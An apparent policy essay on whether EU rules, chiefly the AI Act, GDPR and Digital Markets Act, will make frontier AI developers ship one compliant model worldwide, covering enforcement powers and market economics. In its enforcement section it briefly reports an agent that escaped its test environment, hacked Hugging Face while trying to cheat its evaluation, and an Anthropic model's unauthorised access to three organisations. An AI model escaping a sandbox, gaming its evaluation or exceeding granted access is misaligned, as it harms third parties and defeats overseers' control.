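# The Brussels effect and frontier AI: one compliant model worldwide, or a separate release for Europe

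## What the Brussels effect is and the five conditions it needs

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through market forces, without treaties or coercion. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If it finds one set of practices easier to run than two, it follows the same rules elsewhere, so customers outside the EU get a product that meets EU law even though their local law doesn't require it. The name comes from the 2012 article *The Brussels Effect* by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who expanded it into a book of the same title in 2020. Patrin's review of the book, *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (2021), gives an example from experience. As a consultant in Brussels, Patrin used to travel to Japan to brief manufacturers on coming EU legislation, and they planned their future production around it.

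The Brussels effect extends an earlier American idea, the "California effect". California has a large market and strict environmental rules, so a firm that must meet those rules has a reason to build everything to the same standard. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) applies this idea to the world economy and places the result somewhere between cooperation and coercion. Foreign companies would often prefer a different rule, but they adjust because losing European customers would cost them more than complying.

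Critics think this is too generous to the EU. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, treats conditions on market access as a form of coercion and objects that the people who live under the resulting rules had no say in them. Bradford replies that the EU was mostly trying to build its own single market and that its influence abroad was a by-product. The two sides disagree about whether the effect is legitimate, but both assume that it happens. The evidence from privacy law, discussed later, shows that this is less certain than either side suggests.

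Bradford distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. The de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. The de jure effect occurs when other governments pass laws modelled on EU rules. She argues that the first tends to produce the second, because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals that have not. There is little evidence for this. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) found only one EU rule for which anyone had shown it happening, a scheme for environmental management and auditing.

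Governments have many other reasons to copy Brussels. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) points out that EU rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, so they suit countries with few regulators of their own. The EU also rewards imitation in some fields. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has judged that country's protection adequate. Japan obtained such a decision after raising its standards. Siegmann and Anderljung report that 13 countries adopted data privacy laws in 2019 and 2020 and another 13 revised theirs, almost all under European influence. Countries can adopt such laws even if no company has voluntarily changed its conduct, so the number of EU-style laws abroad is poor evidence for the de facto effect.

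### The five conditions

The de facto effect is the core of the theory. Bradford argues that it needs five conditions at once: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, a preference for strict rules, a regulatory target that cannot move away, and a product or practice that the company cannot easily split between markets.

Market size matters because a foreign company weighs what it earns from access against what it spends on adjusting. When Bradford wrote in 2014, the EU had about 500 million consumers and an economy of roughly $17 trillion. Brexit later removed about 15% of that market. The share of a company's sales that depends on Europe matters more than the market's total size. For example, an EU directive on scrapped cars regulates recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals. Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which had a strong presence in Europe, adapted to it. The directive had almost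 no effect on American manufacturers because they sold very few cars there.

Regulatory capacity means institutions that can write workable rules and punish those who break them. The Commission has this capacity in competition policy, where it has imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel. It lacks it in corporate taxation because the member states have kept that power, so there is no common EU tax rule for anyone to follow abroad. Bradford gives the fast-growing Asian economies as an example of large markets with weak regulators. Their output has grown faster than the expertise and enforcement they need to use access to their consumers as leverage. A company that expects no penalty has little reason to change its product for that market, let alone worldwide.

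The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere. A product that satisfies the strictest regulator usually satisfies the others too, so the strictest rules become the default standard. The EU's rules have not always been the strictest. Until the 1980s, the United States had stricter consumer and environmental protection rules, and European firms adjusted to them. The US again had the higher standard in corporate governance after it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

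The argument assumes that a company can obey the strict rule without breaking another one, so it doesn't cover a company whose governments make incompatible demands. Strictness isn't always enough, either. Bradford notes that technology companies have not adopted China's rules on online speech worldwide, although those are stricter than Europe's. She explains that companies want to be associated with the values behind the European rules. That may well be right, but the five conditions don't include that motive.

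Next, the target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning that the regulated activity cannot move out of the regulator's reach. Consumers are the standard example. A family will not leave the EU over stricter toy safety rules, so a toymaker must meet the rules or lose those customers. Capital can move more easily. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could take their business to another financial centre, just as a shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another. Once the target has left, the strict rule no longer binds it, and other countries may feel pressure to loosen their own rules to attract the business. Siegmann and Anderljung extend the condition to buyers' reactions. If compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful and customers turn away from it, the European market shrinks and the compliant version becomes harder to sell abroad.

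These four conditions explain why a company would obey EU rules in Europe, but not why it would also obey them in Brazil. That requires the fifth condition, non-divisibility, which means that keeping different versions or practices for different markets is legally, technically or economically impractical. Bradford says this condition explains the most in the theory. Where it is missing, companies follow EU rules only in the EU. Film distributors, for example, put region codes on DVDs so that they could vary release dates, content and prices by region. An employer can give its French staff the holidays that French law demands and its American staff far fewer.

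### Three kinds of non-divisibility

The legal kind is the most absolute. In 2001 General Electric wanted to buy Honeywell, another American company, which made aerospace and avionics products, for $42 billion. The US Justice Department approved the deal on condition that the companies sell some businesses, but on July 3 the European Commission announced that it would prohibit the merger. Arnold & Porter's *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell* (2002) attributes the split to a difference in doctrine: European officials feared that adding Honeywell's products to GE's range would strengthen a company that already led its markets. The American approval then had no effect, because two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another.

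GE/Honeywell is the usual example of the Brussels effect, but it is unlike most of the cases the theory covers. GE never compared the cost of one version with the cost of two. A merger is a single act, so any authority that can block it can block it everywhere. With most products, a company that is banned from selling one in the EU can still legally sell it elsewhere.

Technical non-divisibility arises when a company could lawfully treat markets differently but has no practical way to do so. Bradford's main example is data. In her 2014 account, Google had difficulty separating the data it collected in the EU from the rest, so it had to bring its global operations into line with the most demanding European standard. She also describes how the EU's emissions trading scheme required airlines to hold permits for the whole of any flight that landed at a European airport. Only 9% of the emissions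 on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace, yet the airline needed permits for all of them. It could have shortened the regulated leg by landing on an island in the Atlantic, but fewer people would have bought tickets for the slower journey.

As the island stopover suggests, "technically impossible" often means "possible but expensive", and the cost can fall. Bradford says as much. If a rule covers a company's whole operation because the company cannot separate its users, the company has a reason to develop ways of separating them. Technical non-divisibility can therefore be temporary, and an example of it from 2014 may no longer hold.

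The economic kind depends only on cost. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, applies to every company that wants to sell chemicals in the EU. A manufacturer could run one production line for Europe and another for everyone else, but it would lose the savings of a single process. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH wherever it was sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products. Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its output, which shows that a company can standardize most of its production without standardizing all of it.

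Genetically modified crops show how the kinds of indivisibility can overlap. An American farmer can grow modified maize for the home market and conventional maize for Europe, but has to keep the two apart from planting onwards, with separate fields, protection against drifting pollen, and separate equipment, storage and shipping. Some farmers have decided this is not worth the trouble and plant only varieties the EU has approved. Other food is much easier to make in separate versions for different markets. Patrin notes that tastes differ so much between countries that food companies often tailor products to each market anyway, and a company that already makes several versions pays little extra to make one of them comply with EU rules.

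A company that could easily divide its product may still follow EU rules everywhere, because it wants a single global brand or doesn't want to tell its American customers that it takes better care of Europeans. Bradford includes this motive in her account of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), argues for treating it separately from cost, and the distinction seems right. If cost forces a company to follow EU rules everywhere, its customers abroad may be stuck with a standard that neither they nor the company wanted. If the company does so because those customers value the protection, no one's preferences are overridden. Cheaper ways of separating customers would also end uniformity that results from cost, but not uniformity that results from what customers value.

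### The evidence from privacy law

The best-studied test is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, including the rights to see it, have it erased, and take it to a competing service (portability). Rustad and Koenig note in *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* that it also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to consumers inside it. It does not cover an American company's dealings with American customers, so what companies did for those customers is a fair measure of the de facto effect.

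The theory looked strong at first. Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies in the spring of 2018 and applied the new versions to users everywhere. *The GDPR Effect Will Reverberate Way Beyond Europe*, a trade-press report from that time in AdExchanger, adds that Microsoft extended GDPR-like rights to consumers around the world. Microsoft also required all its suppliers to comply, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, and such demands reached Australian software firms that had no European customers. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) later compared the policies on companies' American and European websites by hand and found that 75% of the sampled firms used the same policy for both. The pattern was consistent with firms avoiding the cost of running different standards in different parts of the business, but not with firms fearing a fine in case the American policy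 somehow applied to a European.

Frankenreiter came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019 and tracked the changes with text analysis, machine learning and manual coding. Many American services revised their policies around the time the GDPR arrived, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant practices for everyone. Most of those that changed their policies to meet the GDPR actively limited the reach of at least some of the new protections, and most services ended up giving EU consumers more protection than American ones.

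Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that three quarters of firms use one policy, while Frankenreiter found that most services treat the two groups differently. Different samples and periods may explain some of the gap, but the studies also measure different things. A company can publish one document worldwide that reserves certain rights for EU residents. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis would count that as the same policy, even though Americans would not have those rights. Frankenreiter's finding is therefore more informative about what Americans can demand from a company.

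Both studies rely on what companies write, because outsiders can seldom see what companies do with data. Trackers, the third-party services that follow people from site to site, are an exception, because a researcher can load a page and count the connections to them. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) did this for 525 globally popular websites. The sites made on average 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain than when visited from countries outside the EU. Sites tended to show cookie banners, the notices that ask for consent to tracking, in every country, mainly in EU countries, or nowhere. The study interprets the 28% of sites that showed banners everywhere as a moderate Brussels effect. For many of the others, it suggests the term "Brussels shield", meaning that the law protects people in the EU but not people elsewhere.

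This counts against the claim that data is technically non-divisible. A website can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address and instantly decide whether to load the trackers, and by 2026 many sites evidently did so. WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, did something similar in January 2021, when it announced a compulsory privacy update but applied some of the most criticised parts only to users outside Europe. Three years earlier, the same group of companies had applied its new privacy policy worldwide.

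Whether a company extends a European requirement worldwide can vary within one field of law, and even within one company. For each practice, it seems to depend on how early in the making of the product the requirement applies, and how much money the company gives up by extending it to people who have no legal claim to it. A privacy policy costs little to extend, but tracking earns money, and a site can switch it off for one country at a time.

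### The question for frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for others to download.

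Three EU laws affect frontier AI models. The GDPR governs the personal data used in training and running them. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platform companies, which the EU designates as gatekeepers, may favour their own products and combine personal data from different services. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and includes duties for developers of the most capable models.

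Siegmann and Anderljung, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, thought a de facto effect likely for parts of it. They also warned against generalizing from the GDPR. Collecting data is one of the first steps in making a digital product, so a company that wants two standards may have to run two systems from the start, and much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the number of users. Other rules for AI may not share those features. A chatbot that has to tell Europeans they are talking to a machine needs one extra line of text, which the developer can leave out everywhere else. They were even more doubtful about the Digital Markets Act, because they expected platforms to be able to vary their conduct by region at low cost and to profit from doing so.

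They describe a company as deciding whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell one product or two, though in practice it will make both decisions together. Only a company that stays and sells the compliant product everywhere produces a de facto Brussels effect. A developer whose model Europe restricts could change it everywhere, make a European version, or stay out of the EU market.

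## What EU law asks of frontier models and whether it can be enforced

Two of Bradford's conditions, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, depend on the regulator. For frontier models, most of the relevant rules are in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act mainly regulates AI by its use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These rules apply to the model itself, whatever its customers do with it.

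### What developers have to do

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties in two tiers. Every provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give companies that build on a model the information they need to use it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

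The second tier of the *EU AI Act* covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The main test is whether a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second would need over 300 years to do that many.

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's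 list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Developers who publish an open-weight model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still owe the copyright policy and the training summary. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the exemption ends once a model falls into the systemic-risk category, so it doesn't cover the most capable open-weight models.

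These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). Developers replace their best models so often that few frontier models will still need the extra time.

The EU's rules for frontier models are binding and carry fines, which makes them stricter than federal policy in the United States, where President Trump opposes regulating the sector. But they mostly regulate procedure. The AI Act doesn't set a level of danger above which a developer may not sell a model. The developer chooses the tests, judges the results and decides which safeguards are enough. The Commission can disagree afterwards, but until it rejects a developer's assessment, nobody will know how much the rules forbid. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this much discretion could weaken the rules. They also think the Act assumes that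 a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor fit for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories, has nothing to do with who may release a frontier model.)

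A June 2026 analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, lists measures suggested in the guidance on systemic risk, such as releasing a model in stages, vetting its users, offering it only through an API, watching for misuse and limiting publication of the weights. The analysis cites Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, as an example of compliance, because Anthropic restricted it to selected partners. This is weak evidence that the Code changed anything. Anthropic said it restricted the model to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, and it might have done the same without any European code.

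Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, July 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In October, Arab 48 found OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral still on the Commission's list of signatories.

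Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A provider of a systemic-risk model that hasn't signed has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*, which the Commission then assesses. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office as expecting providers either to have signed or to meet the Code's three chapters in some other way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and has seen the process from their side. If that description is right, the main effect of refusing to sign is that a company has to explain how it complies.

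### When the Act reaches a foreign developer

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this rule. A model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a product and offers that product to customers. An American company that offers Europeans a chatbot therefore has the same duties even if it never sells them the underlying model separately.

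A second rule covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI. Suppose an American firm runs an AI system in Texas that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon. The firm falls under the Act even if it has never sold the system in France. Gardhouse and colleagues say this rule extends to general-purpose models, but the clause, as reproduced in ETO Agora, a database of AI laws, mentions only AI systems. The narrower reading seems better, and under it a developer can avoid most of the duties for a frontier model by keeping that model off the EU market.

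It is less clear whether that also works for models a developer uses only in-house. Recital 97 of the Act says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and no one's rights are affected. But the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also interprets the recital as denying systemic-risk models the internal-use exemption.

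Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, uses this recital to argue that a model counts as placed on the market when a frontier company integrates it into an internal system with tools and permissions. Staff at these companies rarely use a model without such a system. The opposing argument relies on the Act's articles, which exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Recitals are a weaker basis than articles because they do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

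The dispute is about what counts as research. A model that engineers test for a week before its release plainly qualifies, but a model that the company never intends to sell and that writes much of its code for months is harder to classify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the duties to models used in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of a company's code could easily meet that description.

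In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its closed environment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the agent was trying to cheat on its evaluation. OpenAI later disclosed that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues from this that companies can't assume in-house models fall outside the Act.

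The Commission has taken a position in between. An official told reporters that it will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The duties to assess risks and secure the model are meant to prevent an escape, but on this reading they would bind only after one had happened. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected. The Commission rejects this, and no court has settled it. If the broad reading wins, a developer might no longer be able to avoid the duties by refusing to sell to Europeans.

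### What the Commission can do, and when

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Three articles of the Act describe a rough sequence. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that a provider comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

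Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists four grounds: breaking the rules, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and refusing access to the model. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a developer with few European customers could be fined more than it earns in Europe.

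In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed enforcement procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It may ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with up to the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do. Companies get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine.

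Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. None of the three AI Act articles requires a developer to submit a model and wait for approval. Article 92 doesn't explicitly limit evaluations to released models, but the AI Office can only use them to check a provider's compliance or investigate systemic risk, and the Commission says the rules don't normally apply while a model is still in testing.

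The implementing regulation gives the Commission its closest thing to a power over models before release. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". That wording could cover a model that no European has yet used. The Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the provider has broken the Act. This would be an emergency block on a single model, however, and most releases would never face it.

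A Commission decision to block a model before release might not survive a legal challenge. The Commission based the implementing regulation on provisions that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. The measures listed in Article 93 include restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model. A developer whose model was blocked in advance could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power, and that a developer can't breach duties that only start with release. The Commission could answer that restricting a model's availability includes stopping the first sale, and that the developer had neglected its duties for models already on the market. Nobody has tested these arguments.

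The AI Act doesn't require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. When a developer releases a model in Europe some weeks after the US, it may be finishing its paperwork, or it may be worried about what the Commission will do after the release.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within the first month. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law. Providers of systemic-risk models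 got further questions about their duties under Article 55.

More than 30 companies received requests for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and Arab 48 reports that some were Chinese. The Commission did not name them at first. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, links the requests they received to the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient.

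Legally, this is a step before an investigation, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it one. A request doesn't imply that the recipient has broken the law. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the rules are working because they have already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to describe the information. By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation, withdrawal order or fine under its new powers.

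### Privacy and competition law

The GDPR applies earlier in a model's life than the AI Act does. Text from the open web contains personal data, including names, opinions and personal histories, and a company needs a legal basis to process it. Asking everyone for consent is impractical at that scale, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. People can also object to the use of their data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national privacy authorities, accepted that this basis can work for AI training, depending on the case. It added that unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful too.

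National authorities enforce the GDPR, and their fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. A developer can therefore satisfy the AI Office and still face action from the privacy regulator in Dublin or Rome. A notice on a European website cannot fix a GDPR problem with training, because the model is trained before there is a product to attach the notice to.

The Digital Markets Act does not regulate the training or safety of models. It binds only gatekeepers, and it affects AI when one of them builds an assistant into a phone, a search engine or a messaging app. A gatekeeper that lets its own assistant read the screen or send messages may have to offer rival assistants the same access to the phone. It also needs users' consent before it combines their personal data from several of its services, as personal assistants tend to do. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. The disputes over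 particular Apple, Google and Meta products have been mainly about these two laws and less about the AI Act.

### Capacity and political will

Enforcing the law requires staff. Stan reports that the unit for evaluating models has 36. A Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office had 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. By October, the total was about 125, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

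The AI Office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It also has new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain that the provider is breaking the rules, and it may know things about the model that the AI Office doesn't.

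The AI Office's two relevant teams have only seventy-odd people, but there are also few frontier developers, whereas the GDPR covers nearly every business with a customer database. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems feasible with its current staff if they have the right skills. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the office lacks technical expertise as well as staff. Focusing on fewer companies would do less to fix the shortage of expertise.

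The Commission has also had trouble getting access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos moved more slowly. The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, and Regnier wouldn't say whether the Commission had formally asked for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

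This was a fair description at the time, but the Commission's power to demand access began only in August, so those talks don't show how a company would respond to a demand backed by a fine. More worrying for Brussels, it then took the EU months to test Mythos following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the problem could come up again. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but the US government may have forbidden the company to grant it. Export controls could therefore create the kind of incompatible demands that Bradford's theory doesn't cover.

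People who doubt the EU's resolve also point to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. After a long campaign for delay, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products the EU already regulates. In a 2025 essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anda Bologa described calls for a pause from several governments and asked whether Europe was giving in to a "Washington effect". She thought the duties for general-purpose models would most likely be delayed by 12 to 24 months along with the rest.

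The duties on frontier models took effect on the original date, and the enforcement powers followed a year later as planned. The Omnibus even strengthened the AI Office in some respects. The Office can now inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems that a company has built on its own model. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The delays to the rules on high-risk systems are good evidence that the EU will retreat on those systems when governments and companies complain, but much weaker evidence that it will do the same on frontier models.

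American pressure is harder to discount. In July 2026, after the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said that it would pay a very big price. An anonymous EU official said that Brussels may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. A regulator can usually threaten to shut a company out of its market, but doing so here would also deprive European businesses of the model.

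The Commission went ahead with the Google fine despite this dependence. In January 2026 it also opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both cases show some willingness to confront American companies, but neither would have removed a leading model from the European market. The anonymous official was talking about the EU's full powers, and withdrawal is the most drastic of these.

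Virkkunen seems less troubled by the idea of doing without a model. She told reporters that a company that calls its system very dangerous should naturally not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had asked many questions but had not yet punished anyone.

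## When a developer stays in the EU, and when it sells one version or two

The Commission can threaten to close the European market to an AI model, and the force of that threat depends on how much the market is worth to the developer. In Siegmann and Anderljung's two-step model, that value helps determine whether the developer stays in the EU. Whether it then sells one version or two depends on which product would earn it more elsewhere, so a developer with strong reasons to stay in the EU may still have no reason to sell the European version in the US.

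### What the European market is worth

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world market for AI. Nobody had good figures, so they used three methods. IDC, a market-research firm, put European spending on AI at about $17 billion in 2021, or 20% of a world total of $85 billion. The Commission had assumed that the EU has the same share of the AI market as of the software market, which gave 22%. Third, they took the EU's 15% share of world economic output as a floor.

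None of these figures measures sales of frontier models, which companies had barely begun to sell at the time. IDC's figure also includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland, and it counts money spent on developing AI as well as on using it. The 15% is a guess that AI will sell in Europe at least in proportion to the size of the European economy.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing allows a rough estimate of the EU's share of its sales. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion, leaving a little over $1.5 billion for the rest of the world. That includes Britain, Japan, South Korea and many other countries besides the EU, so an EU share of 15% or 20% is plausible, but 30% is unlikely. The share may be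 rising. CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* quoted the company in November 2025 as calling Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region, with revenue running at more than nine times the level of a year earlier.

Foreign markets look much larger when measured by consumer use than by revenue. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, came from outside the US, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But consumers bring in little of the revenue, which is the better guide to whether a developer will stay in the EU. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and only $789 million from subscriptions.

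If Europe accounts for 15% of a developer's worldwide turnover, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of that turnover would equal a fifth of one year's European sales. A developer that expected such a fine once in several years would do better to pay it than to leave.

Even an unprofitable developer can want European customers. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 at $8.06 billion, far more than its revenue. Leaving Europe would have increased that loss if European customers paid more than it cost to serve them, because training a model costs the same whether or not Europeans use it. The main exception is a developer short of computing capacity, which loses much less by leaving if it can sell Europe's share of that capacity to customers elsewhere.

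### Customers, substitutes and dependence

A developer's gain from staying also depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how many customers it loses when compliance makes its model a little more expensive or less useful. Households won't leave the EU to get a better chatbot, but businesses can move some of their activity. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a manufacturer that dislikes the rules on machinery might build its next factory elsewhere, though it will seldom move an existing one. Work done with an AI model is easier to move than a factory. A bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York could have its New York office do the tasks that need a model unavailable in Europe. The developer would then still earn some revenue from its European customers after leaving the EU.

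Customers can also replace the product. Siegmann and Anderljung expected Europeans who turned away from regulated AI to use ordinary software or human labour instead, since any other AI product in the EU would face the same rules. They thought this would become harder as AI improved and businesses came to rely on it. But if one developer holds a model back while its competitors keep selling theirs, its customers can switch to another AI model. The closest substitutes are other American models. Customers can also use models from Mistral, a French developer, or open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

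Experts disagree about how good the alternatives to American models are. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises advice from more than 100 experts, who called models below the frontier an imperfect substitute for frontier models. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) finds the fear of losing access a bit hysterical. She points out that open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap and that companies in Europe and the US are adopting them widely.

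Both views can be right, depending on the task. A slightly weaker model will do for sorting customer emails, but perhaps not for finding security flaws before an attacker does. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* describes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese startup Z.ai, as approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. It also reports that Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Under such limits, European companies would still have any weights they had already downloaded, but those models would become outdated.

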